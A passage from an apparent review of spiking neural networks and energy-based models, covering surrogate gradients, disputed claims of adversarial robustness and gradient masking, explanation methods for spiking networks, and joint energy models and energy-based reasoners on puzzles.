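Here α is the leak factor, the fraction of the potential that the neuron keeps from one step to the next. S_i[t] is 1 if input neuron i fires at time t and 0 otherwise, w_i is the weight of its connection, and ϑ is the threshold. O[t−1] is 1 if the neuron itself fired at the previous step, so the last term lowers the potential after each spike.

Suppose the leak factor is 0.5, the threshold is 1 and the weighted input is 0.6 at every step. The potential goes 0.6, 0.9, 1.05, and the neuron fires at the third step. Subtracting the threshold leaves the potential at 0.125 in the fourth step, and the neuron fires again at the seventh step and every fourth step after that. In designs where the potential returns to zero after a spike, this neuron would fire every third step. A constant input of 0.5 or less would never make it fire, because the potential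 approaches twice the input without reaching it.

A spiking network has to convert an ordinary image into spikes. In Poisson coding, each pixel produces random spikes, and brighter pixels produce them more often. In direct coding, the first layer receives the same pixel values at every time step and produces the first spikes.

### Training without a slope

Backpropagation adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the output. In the example, the neuron first fires at the third step for any constant input between about 0.571 and 0.667, so raising the input from 0.6 to 0.61 doesn't change when it first fires. Within that range the output's slope is zero, so backpropagation leaves the weights unchanged. At the edges the output jumps and has no slope.

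A surrogate gradient is a smooth stand-in for this slope. When the network processes an input, each neuron still either fires or doesn't. When the error travels back, the training software pretends that the firing step had a gentle slope, steepest at the threshold. One common choice, based on the arctangent function, is

1 / (1 + π²(V − ϑ)²).

This gives slopes of 0.39, 0.91 and 0.98 for the potentials 0.6, 0.9 and 1.05, so training adjusts the weights most when the neuron is close to firing. A rectangular surrogate gives a constant slope inside a window around the threshold and zero outside it. With a window from 0.75 to 1.25, the slope at 0.6 would be zero.

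None of these curves matches the true slope, which is zero almost everywhere. Training still works well despite the error, and Xu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which surrogates of several shapes all produced accurate networks. Engineers can also avoid most of the problem by training an ordinary network, copying its weights into spiking neurons and adjusting the thresholds until the firing rates roughly match the original outputs.

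### Two earlier cases of gradient masking

The first well-known dispute about a brain-inspired defence concerned non-spiking networks. In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (2017), Aran Nayebi and Surya Ganguli took inspiration from the strongly nonlinear responses of dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives its input. They trained networks whose units were saturated, meaning that they operated where their response curves are almost flat, so a small change in the input should have little effect on the output. On the MNIST digits, these networks resisted gradient attacks better than earlier defences, although they were trained without adversarial examples.

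Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge published a reply within weeks. They found that the attacks had failed because of the limited precision of computer arithmetic. For example, the sigmoid, a standard S-shaped response curve, has a slope of s(1 − s) when its output is s. For an input of 20, the true slope is about two billionths, but in single-precision arithmetic, which neural networks commonly use, s rounds to exactly 1 and the calculated slope is exactly zero. A zero gradient gives an attacker no direction to follow, even if a small change to the input would fool the network. Brendel and Bethge stabilised the calculation, and the attacks then worked. They concluded that nobody had yet shown the robustness of saturated networks to be more than a numerical effect. Hinton's group compared the gradients of its matrix capsules with those in this known case of false robustness.

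Even without rounding errors, gradient masking can result from a function with many jumps, randomness inside the network, or a backward pass that doesn't match the forward one.

In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2020), Chang Xiao, Peilin Zhong and Changxi Zheng proposed a defence that keeps only the k largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. It imitates the way active neurons in the brain can suppress their neighbours. If k is 2 and the outputs are 0.90, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.10, the layer passes on 0.90 and 0.50. If the third output then rises by 0.02, the value passed on for it jumps from 0 to 0.51, and the value for the second drops to 0. The gradient before the change doesn't reflect this jump, because it describes only the current winners. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng argued that such jumps would defeat gradient attacks while still allowing the network to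 learn.

Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini, Brendel and Aleksander Mądry tested this defence and twelve others in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), designing an attack for each. For k-winners-take-all, they made many small random changes to each image and averaged the effects on the output. This smoothed out the jumps and showed the general direction in which the error rises. Changing the images in that direction reduced the network's accuracy almost to zero.

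### The claim of inherent robustness

In the same year, Saima Sharmin, Nitin Rathi, Priyadarshini Panda and Kaushik Roy made the best-known claim for spiking networks in *Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks*. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, spiking versions of standard image classifiers kept more of their accuracy under gradient attacks than ordinary versions did. The advantage was clearest when the attacker had no access to the network and had to prepare the attack images on a different one.

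Sharmin and her colleagues offered two explanations. Poisson coding turns pixel values into a limited number of spikes, so a slight change in brightness may have no effect, especially when the network runs for only a few time steps. The leak also makes the effect of each neuron's input fade over time, including the effect of any small disturbance. Both are plausible reasons for real robustness, but random, coarse inputs also make it harder to calculate a useful gradient.

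The reported robustness was modest. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (Luu and Luu, 2026) lists the input-coding approach's accuracy on CIFAR-100 as 64.4% on normal images, 15.5% after an attack with a single gradient step and 6.3% after one with several steps. "Inherent robustness" therefore meant misclassifying somewhat fewer attacked images than an ordinary network, and even this advantage depended on how good the attack was.

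Liang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Adversarial Attack in Spiking Neural Networks with Spike-Compatible Gradient*, showed how easily an attack could stall. Their surrogate gradient was zero outside a window around the firing threshold, so if too many neurons fell outside their windows, the gradient for the whole input was zero and the attack could not continue. To restore the gradient, they randomly flipped a limited number of input spikes until it reappeared. They also found that attacks could stall on networks trained with cross-entropy, and that adjusting the firing threshold in the second-to-last layer fixed this.

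With these changes, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time on most benchmarks. Liang and colleagues still concluded that spiking networks were more robust than ordinary ones. Lin and Sengupta (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning*, describe that finding as meaning that attackers had to change the input more. Both results can be true, because a network can require larger changes and still fail almost every time an attacker can make them.

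### Attacks with a better surrogate

An attacker can use a different surrogate from the one used to train the network. Xu and colleagues tested how much this choice matters by running the same strong multi-step attack, Auto-PGD, with seven surrogates, changing only the curve used in the backward pass. For the two CIFAR data sets, they used 1,000 images that each network had classified correctly and let the attack change each pixel by at most about 3% of its range. The table gives the proportion of these images on which the attack fooled the network, with the least and the most effective surrogate.

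| Network | Data set | Least effective surrogate | Most effective surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, trained with a surrogate | CIFAR-10 | 17.4% | 94.6% |
| Undefended, trained with a surrogate | CIFAR-100 | 19.7% | 99.0% |
| Undefended, converted from an ordinary network | CIFAR-10 | 21.8% | 94.1% |
| Undefended spiking ResNet | ImageNet | 94.8% | 100% |

In the first row, someone who tried only the "fast sigmoid" surrogate would have reported that the network withstood more than 80% of attacks. With the arctangent surrogate, it withstood about 5%. The network and the limit on pixel changes were the same in both tests, so the difference is entirely due to the gradient the attacker used.

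No surrogate gave the strongest attack in every case. A piecewise exponential curve was among the weakest on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but the strongest on ImageNet. The surrogate used in training does not always give the strongest attack either. Xu and colleagues attacked networks trained with HIRE, a defence that adds crafted noise to the input during training and has its own surrogate. On CIFAR-10, that surrogate gave the strongest attack, fooling the network on 98.5% of images. On CIFAR-100, it fooled the network on only 68.0%, while a piecewise linear curve reached 95.9%.

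These results cast doubt on the earlier comparisons. Özdenizci and Legenstein (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion*, call the evaluations by Sharmin's group and others insufficient because they ignored the effect of the attacker's surrogate, and propose attacking each network with an ensemble of surrogates. Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, use the same approach, in which a network passes only if it withstands attacks using every surrogate. They warn that the common practice of attacking with only the surrogate used in training can create "a false sense of security".

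Özdenizci and Legenstein also reported that a spiking network converted from an ordinary one can be more robust than one trained directly with spikes, contrary to a widely held view. They gave an ordinary network adversarial training, converted it, and continued the adversarial training with spikes. Against their ensemble attacks, the gains in robustness were up to twice as large as with methods that used spikes from the start. Much of that robustness therefore began in the ordinary network.

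### Networks that learn by local rules

Lin and Sengupta studied spiking networks that are also closer to the brain in how they learn. Backpropagation sends errors back through the same weights that carried the signal forward, and biological synapses have no obvious way to do this. Feedback alignment sends errors back through fixed random weights instead. A related method sends the output error directly to every layer through its own random connections, and a third gives each layer its own error to reduce. All three were less accurate than backpropagation. On CIFAR-10, one small spiking network scored 74.5% with backpropagation and between 63.2% and 71.2% with these methods.

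The locally trained networks looked more robust under standard attacks because the attack used the same random connections to calculate its gradient. Random feedback can train a network because the forward weights gradually adapt to it, but it is a poor guide to which pixels matter. Lin and Sengupta confirmed this by replacing the true weights in the attacker's backward pass with random numbers, one layer at a time. The attack weakened with each replacement until its strength levelled off at four layers.

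Lin and Sengupta instead copied the trained weights into an identical network and calculated the gradient there by ordinary backpropagation. The resulting images fooled the locally trained networks far more effectively, and they concluded that the earlier resilience was "largely an artifact of gradient obfuscation", another term for gradient masking. The mistake could also undermine adversarial training, because training with weak attacks would prepare a network only for weak attacks.

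Ordinary networks still lost more accuracy than spiking ones under the improved one-step attack. Lin and Sengupta attribute the difference to the rounding effect of all-or-nothing spikes. This only weakly supports the original claim, because the networks were small and the attacker still needed a surrogate for the spiking networks but had exact gradients for the ordinary ones. Even the multi-step attacks used only three steps. Lin and Sengupta suggest that energy-based and predictive coding networks may gain robustness in other ways, and call for equally careful tests of these networks.

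### How much robustness is left

Even a weak attack can defeat some undefended spiking networks. In *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a standard spiking classifier on CIFAR-100 that was 71.42% accurate on normal images. A single-step gradient attack reduced its accuracy to 5.92%. Seven smaller steps reduced it to 0.18%, and forty to 0.02%.

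Wang and colleagues traced much of this weakness to neurons whose potential lies close to the threshold. If random noise with standard deviation σ disturbs a neuron that is below the threshold, the chance that it crosses is

1 − Φ((ϑ − V)/σ),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. With a threshold of 1 and noise of 0.1, a neuron at 0.95 has about a 31% chance of firing by mistake, while a neuron at 0.6 has about three chances in 100,000. Rounding therefore protects neurons far from the threshold but makes those near it fragile. An attacker can concentrate on the fragile ones, which are also the neurons for which a surrogate gives the largest gradients.

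Their defence, called threshold guarding, penalises potentials near the threshold during training and adds noise to the neurons so that a small disturbance changes only the probability of a spike. The table shows how it affects a larger network's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Normal images | One step | Seven steps | Forty steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.3% | 14.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
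| Threshold guarding | 88.8% | 51.4% | 11.7% | 0.5% |
| Adversarial training | 91.3% | 39.1% | 21.2% | 12.9% |
| Regularised adversarial training with threshold guarding | 87.3% | 69.2% | 54.6% | 33.1% |

The regularised version of adversarial training also limits how quickly the network's output can change with its input. Threshold guarding alone appears very effective against one-step attacks but almost useless against forty-step attacks. It helps when combined with adversarial training, though the combination loses some accuracy on normal images. On CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues also used Auto-PGD and averaged the attack's gradients over the network's random noise. There, threshold guarding combined with plain adversarial training kept 7.5% accuracy after forty steps, compared with 3.6% for adversarial training alone.

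Xu and colleagues found similar results for defended networks. Their most robust network was adversarially trained with a large supply of artificially generated images. On CIFAR-10, an attack using the best surrogate fooled it on 56.0% of the images it had classified correctly. Its accuracy before the attack was only 66.8%, so it would classify about 29% of all images correctly under attack. A defence designed for spiking networks, which controls how information is spread over the time steps, did much worse. Auto-PGD defeated it on at least 99.7% of CIFAR-10 images, whichever surrogate the attacker used. The robustness that reliably holds up under strong testing thus comes mostly from adversarial training, which can also benefit ordinary networks.

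Luu and Luu disagree, reporting that some spiking networks are robust without any defence. Their best example is a 50-layer spiking ResNet that scored 73.3% on normal CIFAR-10 images and 40.6% after a seven-step attack. A network with regularised adversarial training had scored 22.7% under an attack with the same settings, though it was 92.7% accurate on normal images. They attribute the robustness to sparse gradients, meaning many of the values an attacker would follow are zero. One source of these zeros is max pooling, which passes a gradient only to the largest value in each neighbourhood. When they replaced it with average pooling, accuracy under attack fell to 33.3%, while accuracy on normal images rose to 75.3%.

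This ablation shows that pooling affects the result, but not whether the network became harder to fool or only harder to attack by gradient. Luu and Luu acknowledge that obfuscated gradients may have influenced their scores, but argue against it because the gradients kept a stable overall size. However, a surrogate gradient can be a reasonable size and still point in a poor direction. A similar network also did much worse in another study. Luu and Luu's 18-layer version lost about 53% of its correct answers under attack, while an undefended network of the same type and depth lost 93% when Xu and colleagues attacked it with almost the same limit on pixel changes. The two networks encoded images differently, so the second result does not directly refute the first. An ensemble attack on Luu and Luu's networks would be a better test.

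Robustness to attacks prepared on another network has held up somewhat better. Xu and colleagues found that images crafted to fool spiking networks often fail on ordinary ones, and vice versa. Krotov and Hopfield had seen the same with dense memories. This means only that the two kinds of network make different mistakes. Because a defender might try to exploit this by running both together, Xu and colleagues built an attack that combines gradients from several networks and adjusts its mix of surrogates as it runs. Against some pairings of spiking networks with vision transformers, it was up to 91.4% more effective than standard attacks.

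These studies all concern classifiers, which give one answer per image. Kang and Baek (2026), in *Fluently Lying*, attacked four spiking object detectors, which draw labelled boxes around objects in an image. All four lost most of their accuracy. Three failed in the usual way, by not reporting objects. The fourth, EMS-YOLO, kept 71% of its detections after a ten-step attack, but nearly all of them were wrong, and its accuracy score fell from 0.528 to 0.042. An ordinary detector with similar initial accuracy lost 99.6% of its detections under the same attack. A safety monitor that counted detections would flag the ordinary detector's failure but could miss EMS-YOLO's.

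Kang and Baek suspect the cause is the kind of arithmetic EMS-YOLO uses, because only EMS-YOLO, of the four, used arithmetic simple enough for the most energy-efficient chips. With a single example, they can't separate the effect of the arithmetic from that of the network's other peculiarities. A stronger attack also removed 89% of EMS-YOLO's detections, making it behave more like the others. The result is still a warning about reliability, because a spiking network that keeps producing confident answers under attack has not necessarily withstood it.

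### Heat maps made from spikes

The missing slope that misled attackers can also mislead people who want to understand the network. Grad-CAM, a popular post-hoc method, uses gradients to estimate how strongly each part of a layer supports a chosen class, and shows the result as a heat map. Kim and Panda (2021) applied it to a spiking network in *Visual Explanations from Spiking Neural Networks using Interspike Intervals*. The surrogate's errors accumulated from layer to layer, and the maps for the early layers came out nearly uniform.

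Kim and Panda's alternative, the spike activation map, needs no gradients. It relies on evidence from neuroscience that spikes in quick succession carry more information, since they are more likely to make the next neuron fire. For a neuron that fires at time t, every earlier spike at time t′ contributes

exp(−γ|t − t′|),

where γ controls how quickly old spikes stop counting. With γ = 0.5, a neuron that also fired one and two steps ago scores 0.97, and a neuron that last fired eight and ten steps ago scores 0.025. A neuron that is silent at time t scores zero. Adding up the scores at each position in a layer gives a heat map for every time step.

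On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories, the maps often highlighted the main object. In early layers they picked out details such as a lion's eyes and nose, and in later layers its whole face. Kim and Panda concluded that timing makes spiking networks more interpretable than ordinary ones.

Their evaluation does not establish this. They measured each map's error against a Grad-CAM map from an ordinary network, using only the time step at which the two maps were most alike. A low error therefore shows that the map resembles a post-hoc explanation of a different model, but not that it is faithful, because the spiking network might have relied on something else in the picture. The method also ignores the weights and the predicted class, so it produces the same map whether someone asks why the network predicted "lion" or why it didn't predict "dog". This is a more extreme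 form of the problem that Gu found in saliency maps.

Kim and Panda also compared maps before and after a one-step attack. The spiking network's maps changed less than the ordinary network's, which they saw as a benefit for secure systems. But they used a different method to make each network's maps, which could explain the difference. Also, if an attack changes the network's answer, a map that stays the same does not show why the answer changed.

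Kim and Panda got better evidence by placing two pictures side by side. The maps covered both objects at first and settled on one of them in later time steps. In the examples shown, this was the object the network named, but Kim and Panda did not interfere with the highlighted neurons to see whether the answer would change.

### Testing explanations of spiking networks

Nguyen, Nauta and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Attribution Explanations for Spiking Neural Networks*, tested such explanations more directly. Feature attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the answer. Their method, temporal spike attribution, combines the timing of spikes with the network's weights and the probability it gives to each class, both of which Kim and Panda left out. It can therefore show evidence against a class as well as for it. One version also gives each missing spike a small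 negative score, because when a neuron doesn't fire, the next neuron's potential leaks away.

The team tested the networks on two tasks. In the first, the networks had to identify which of two sensors were active, using data the team had created, and were over 93% accurate. In the second, they had to recognise activities such as sleeping or eating breakfast from switches and motion sensors in two people's homes. Their accuracy on this task was only about 50% after adjusting for how common each activity was, compared with 9% for always guessing the most common one.

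Nguyen and colleagues then judged the explanations in four ways:

- For correctness, they inverted the most important parts of the input first and measured how quickly accuracy fell.
- For completeness, they shuffled the parts with a score of zero, which should leave the answer unchanged.
- For continuity, they varied the length of sensor activity slightly and checked that the explanation stayed similar.
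- For compactness, they added up the sizes of all the scores, on the view that smaller explanations are easier to read.

The correctness test comes closest to a causal test because it changes whatever the explanation marks as important and measures the output. The table gives its results for the artificial data; lower scores are better.

| Hidden processing in the network | Kim and Panda's method | Spikes and weights | Spikes, weights and silence |
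|---|---|---|---|
| Shallowest network | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Middle network | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Deepest network | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.52 |

Including silence helped in all three networks, while including the weights helped only in the shallowest. Silence should matter in the artificial task, where an inactive sensor is half of the answer, but it also improved the scores on the home data. A map of spikes alone can therefore leave out much of what a spiking network uses. The comparison is slightly unfair to Kim and Panda, who designed their method for images and never claimed it worked on sensor data, as Nguyen and colleagues note.

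The version that counts silence also scored between 0.96 and 1.00 for completeness, where 1 is perfect. This is less impressive than it sounds because this version gives a nonzero score to almost every moment of the input, whether or not a sensor was active, and the test shuffles only the moments scored zero.

The explanations were useful in individual cases. When one network misclassified breakfast as lunch, the scores showed that it had linked the kitchen cupboard more strongly to lunch and had a slight bias against breakfast. But the explanations were less reliable in deeper networks, as the table shows. There, the scores for a single sensor tended to alternate between positive and negative, perhaps because the method multiplies small numbers of both signs from layer to layer. The deepest network tested had only two hidden layers, with ten neurons each on the artificial task. The tests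 changed only the inputs, so they can show which sensor readings mattered but not what any hidden neuron represents.

Researchers in this area do not treat spiking networks as transparent. Kim and Panda wrote that the internal behaviour of spiking networks was less well understood than that of ordinary networks. Nguyen and colleagues warned that spiking networks might be ready for practical use but remain unused "because they lack transparency". They classify their own method and the two earlier ones they discuss as post-hoc, including one for a network with no hidden layers. *A Novel Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection Approach for Spiking Neural Networks* (Martinez Seras, Del Ser and colleagues, 2022) likewise adds a separate method to a trained network. The method flags images unlike the training data, then maps the regions that made them look unfamiliar.

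## Energy-based classifiers and reasoning systems (2019–2026)

Spiking networks need separate methods to explain them. Energy-based models are meant to be more directly interpretable, because they produce a number, called the energy, that should show how familiar an image is or how well an answer fits a question. In a Hopfield network, the designer calculates the energy from known memories. Since 2019, researchers have trained large networks to produce the energy, so its meaning depends on what the network has learned.

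The link between energy-based models and the brain is mostly historical. Dai and Du (2026) note in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that adding randomness to Hopfield's update rule gives a Boltzmann machine, in which states with lower energy occur more often. Modern energy-based models keep this relation between energy and probability, but any kind of network can compute the energy.

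### The energy inside a classifier

An energy function E defines a probability density over inputs x:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z.

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Calculating it for images would mean summing exp(−E(x)) over every possible image, which nobody can do. Comparing the probabilities of two images requires only the difference between their energies, because Z cancels out.

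An image classifier gives each class a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. In *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) pointed out that the same scores also define an energy for the image:

E(x) = −log Σ exp(score),

where the sum runs over the classes. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives an image the scores 5, 0 and 0. The exponentials add up to 150.4, so the energy is about −5.01, and the first class has a probability of 98.7%. If another image scores 1, 1 and 1, its energy is about −2.10 and each class has a probability of one third. On this reading, the first image is about 18 times as probable as the second.

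Adding 4 to each of the second image's scores makes them 5, 5 and 5. All three exponentials grow by the same factor, so the class probabilities are still one third each, but the energy falls by 4 to −6.10, and the second image now appears more probable than the first. An ordinary classifier's energy is partly arbitrary because ordinary training depends only on the class probabilities and so does not determine this shift, which can differ from image to image.

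### Training by sampling

Grathwohl and colleagues removed most of this freedom by training the network on the images as well as their labels. Their joint energy model, or JEM, maximises

log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x),

where y is the correct class. The first term is the usual classification objective. The second lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images that the model generates. When the generated images resemble the real ones, the two effects cancel out. Adding the same number to the energy of every possible image still makes no difference, because Z changes to compensate.

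To generate an image, the procedure starts from random noise or an earlier generated image and repeatedly moves it towards lower energy:

x_new = x − (α/2) ∂E/∂x + random noise.

Here α sets the step size. JEM took 20 sampling steps for each training step, and each sampling step required about as much computation as a full training step for an ordinary classifier. In theory, the samples match the model's density only if the number of steps is unlimited and the noise is matched to the step size. Grathwohl and colleagues used much less noise than the theory requires and acknowledged that the result was no longer a valid sampler.

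This shortcut can produce an energy that misrepresents the density of the data. Erik Nijkamp and colleagues tested it in *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* (2019), using simple two-dimensional data whose true density they knew. With runs of 100 very small steps, the generated points matched the data well, but the density defined by the learned energy was much too concentrated. Training can get a short run from noise to something like the data by making the energy steep along the way, even if its lowest points are in the wrong places. When the team used 500 larger steps with enough noise, and continued from earlier samples instead of starting again, the learned energy came close to the true one. With images, the fault appeared as oversaturated pictures when sampling continued for longer than it had in training.

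A companion paper from Nijkamp's group, *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model* (2019), kept the short sampling procedure as an image generator and discarded the energy model. Good generated images are therefore not evidence that low energy means an image is common.

JEM continued its sampling runs from earlier samples, so Nijkamp's result for short runs does not apply to it directly, but its energy also behaved oddly. The 100 generated images with the lowest energy were all cars. Within each class, the images with the lowest energy showed centred objects on white backgrounds. Recently started sampling runs almost always produced frogs, while old runs almost always produced cars. Grathwohl and colleagues thought the sampling method probably caused this.

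### Keeping the training stable

JEM's training regularly broke down, and the team had to restart it from a saved copy or use more sampling steps. In *JEM++*, Yang and Ji (2021) noticed that the sampler produced images with extreme pixel values when training broke down. They limited the gradient used in each sampling step and started sampling from rough approximations of the training images instead of pure noise. They also reused some calculations to save time. These changes made training faster and more stable, although the version with the fewest sampling steps could still fail.

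Yang, Su and Ji (2022) went further in *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models*. They found that small changes to JEM's weights changed its energy sharply, so they used an optimizer that looks for flatter regions. Their model, SADA-JEM, reached 96.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, almost the same as an ordinary classifier's 96.2%. But the optimizer also helps ordinary classifiers, raising this one's accuracy to 97.2%. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding figures were 77.3% for SADA-JEM and 83.4% for the ordinary classifier.

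These images are only 32 pixels wide, and larger ones need more sampling steps. Yang and colleagues wrote that the amount of computation still prevented them from applying the method to large benchmarks such as ImageNet.

### Confidence and unfamiliar images

Grathwohl and colleagues claimed that JEM gave confidence levels that better matched its actual accuracy, detected unfamiliar images and resisted adversarial attacks, while losing little accuracy. On CIFAR-10, JEM was 92.9% accurate, compared with 95.8% for the usual version of the same network. However, JEM lacked batch normalization, a standard component, and the usual version was only 93.6% accurate without it. The fairer comparison is therefore a loss of 0.7 percentage points.

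A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Expected calibration error, a common measure, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. On CIFAR-100, Grathwohl and colleagues found that JEM was almost perfectly calibrated, while the same network with ordinary training was very overconfident. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues later measured calibration errors of 5.5% for an ordinary classifier, 4.2% for JEM and 2.0% for SADA-JEM. Better calibration makes a network's class probabilities more reliable, but it does not show what the energy means.

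A more direct test is whether the energy separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The table gives the results Yang and colleagues reported for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Each figure is the chance that the network scores a randomly chosen familiar image as more familiar than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Measure of familiarity | Network | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Celebrity faces |
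|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low energy | Ordinary classifier | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Low energy | JEM | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Low energy | SADA-JEM, 20 sampling steps | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| High class probability | Ordinary classifier | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| High class probability | JEM | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 |

JEM's energy was better at identifying unfamiliar images than some earlier image generators, which had rated photos of house numbers as more probable than the images they were trained on. But it did worse than the energy of an ordinary classifier that had not been trained to make its energy meaningful. Yang and colleagues attributed this to training JEM on cropped and padded copies of the images, which spread low energy over a wider range of pictures. SADA-JEM kept those copies for classification but removed them from the energy training, and did much better.

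Grathwohl and colleagues also measured how steeply the energy changed around an image, because they expected that a typical image should lie in a broad region of low energy rather than at an isolated point. This raised JEM's score on house numbers from 0.67 to 0.83. The energy function therefore held useful information, but an image's energy alone was a poor guide to whether the image was familiar.

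### Attacks on joint energy models

The case for robustness was that an adversarial image should have high energy. JEM can run a few sampling steps on an image before classifying it, which might move it back towards images like its training data and undo the attack. Grathwohl and colleagues took more precautions against gradient masking than many early studies of spiking networks did. Their gradient attack followed gradients through the sampling steps and averaged over the random noise. They also ran two attacks that use no gradients. The gradient attack was more effective than either, which suggests that its gradients were useful.

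JEM resisted these attacks considerably better than an ordinary classifier, even without the extra sampling steps, and adding ten steps helped further. It was still less robust than adversarially trained networks at many attack sizes. The attacks required a lot of computation, so the team tested only 300 images.

Grathwohl and colleagues also started from noise and changed the image until each network was at least 90% confident that it showed a car. The ordinary classifier reached that confidence on images that were still unstructured noise, while the images produced with JEM had some visible features of cars. As with Krotov and Hopfield's dense memories, recognisable images do not show how hard the network is to fool.

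In *Your Classifier Can Do More*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used AutoAttack, a stronger standard test that combines four attacks, one of which uses random search instead of gradients. They also trained a new model, EB-JDAT, that combines a joint energy model with adversarial training. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Normal images | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 96.1% | 0% |
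| JEM | 92.9% | 4.3% |
| Best of nine adversarial training methods | 87.7% | 55.5% |
| EB-JDAT, based on JEM++ | 90.4% | 64.6% |
| The same without its energy terms | 89.0% | 63.0% |

Energy training alone therefore gave JEM very little protection. Two later joint energy models did better, at about 41% and 30%, but were still well behind adversarial training. The test of JEM++ and SADA-JEM was not fully independent, because one member of Jiang's team had worked on both. The team also had a new method to promote. No one on the team had worked on the original JEM.

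In the ablation in the last two rows, removing the energy terms lowered robustness by less than two points, so most of EB-JDAT's protection came from adversarial training. The energy terms also stabilized training, which collapsed partway through without them. The version without energy terms still beat all nine adversarial training methods, so something else in the set-up must have helped.

Jiang and colleagues also measured how much an attack changed an image's energy. The average change was 10.2 for an ordinary classifier, 5.9 for JEM and 1.5 for a network with standard adversarial training. In that comparison, the networks whose energy changed less were harder to fool. Energy is therefore a useful diagnostic for ordinary classifiers as well as for those designed around it.

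### Answering by descending an energy

An energy can also score a possible answer y to a question x. Alexi Gladstone and colleagues introduced Energy-Based Transformers in 2025 to do this with a transformer. As Malloy, Rajput and colleagues (2026) explain in *Metacognitive Reasoning in Energy Based Models using Instance Based Learning Theory*, the transformer takes a question and a candidate answer and outputs a single number, E(x, y). The candidate starts as random numbers, and each step changes it in the direction that lowers the energy:

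y_new = y − α ∂E/∂y.

Suppose the answer is one number, y, and its energy is (y − 3)². Starting from y = 0 with α = 0.25, the candidate moves to 1.5, 2.25 and 2.63, and the energy falls from 9 to 2.25, 0.56 and 0.14. A real model has to learn an energy function whose low points are good answers. It can take more steps on hard questions and compare several answers by their energies.

Malloy and colleagues say that this allows "interpretable uncertainty modeling". They trained an Energy-Based Transformer with 191 million parameters and used a model of human memory to decide how many steps it should take. But an energy is not automatically a measure of confidence, for the same reason that an ordinary classifier's energy is partly arbitrary. The probability of an answer is

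p(y | x) = exp(−E(x, y)) / Z(x),

and Z is different for each question. Suppose one question has two possible answers with energies 1 and 2, and another has two with energies 10 and 15. The best answer to the first question has a probability of 73%, and the best answer to the second has a probability of 99.3%. The model is more certain about the second question, although its best answer there has a much higher energy. Malloy and colleagues acknowledge that energies have arbitrary units, but still treat them as directly comparable between predictions. That would require training that puts different questions on the same scale, and a test to confirm that it has worked.

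### Energy-based reasoners

Chen, Gladstone and colleagues published the strongest results so far for this approach in *Energy-Based Reasoners* (November 2026). Their model works on the same kind of puzzles as the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and, like it, refines an internal state by applying the same layers repeatedly. The earlier model's layers produce the next state directly, whereas the energy-based reasoner's layers produce an energy, and the model adjusts the state to lower that energy. It stops when the slope of the energy is close to zero, and a simple final layer then translates the state into an answer. If the model has made several attempts, it chooses the one with the lowest energy.

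Chen and colleagues used four kinds of puzzle. Sudoku-Extreme has 422,786 test puzzles, and the model must fill in every cell correctly. The model learned from 1,000 puzzles, each with 1,000 variants made by rearranging it without breaking the rules. In Maze-Hard, the model must find a shortest path through a 30-by-30-cell maze. In N-Queens, it completes a chessboard so that no queen attacks another, and in graph colouring it gives connected points different colours. N-Queens and graph colouring puzzles often have many solutions, so the team also measured how many different ones the model found.

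| Test | Energy-based reasoner | Best earlier result listed |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme, one attempt | 99.4% | 97.9% |
| Sudoku-Extreme, several attempts | 99.9% (5 attempts) | 99.8% (128 attempts) |
| Maze-Hard, one attempt | 87.4% | 87.0% |
| 10×10 N-Queens, one attempt | 99.5% | 89.7% |
| 10×10 N-Queens, share of solutions found in 20 attempts | 92.0% | 57.5% |

The Sudoku model had 1.8 million parameters, while its rivals had 5 to 10 million. It also needed up to 345 times less computation per puzzle than the rival that made 128 attempts. The lead on mazes was well within the variation between training runs. Maze-Hard accepts only one particular shortest path. When Chen and colleagues accepted any shortest path, their model scored 94.1%.

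An ablation supports the energy-based design. When the team replaced energy descent with a directly learned update, single-attempt accuracy on Sudoku fell from 99.0% to 60.1%. However, the rest of the system had been designed for energy descent, and three earlier models with directly learned updates had scored between 87% and 94%. Removing a training term that rewarded the model for settling only on correct answers had a larger effect, reducing accuracy to 45.3%. The comparison with the best rival, 99.4% against 97.9%, therefore better reflects the whole system's advantage.

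The energy also helped identify correct Sudoku answers. Solved puzzles ended with lower energies than unsolved ones, and choosing the attempt with the lowest energy worked almost as well as choosing with the answer key.

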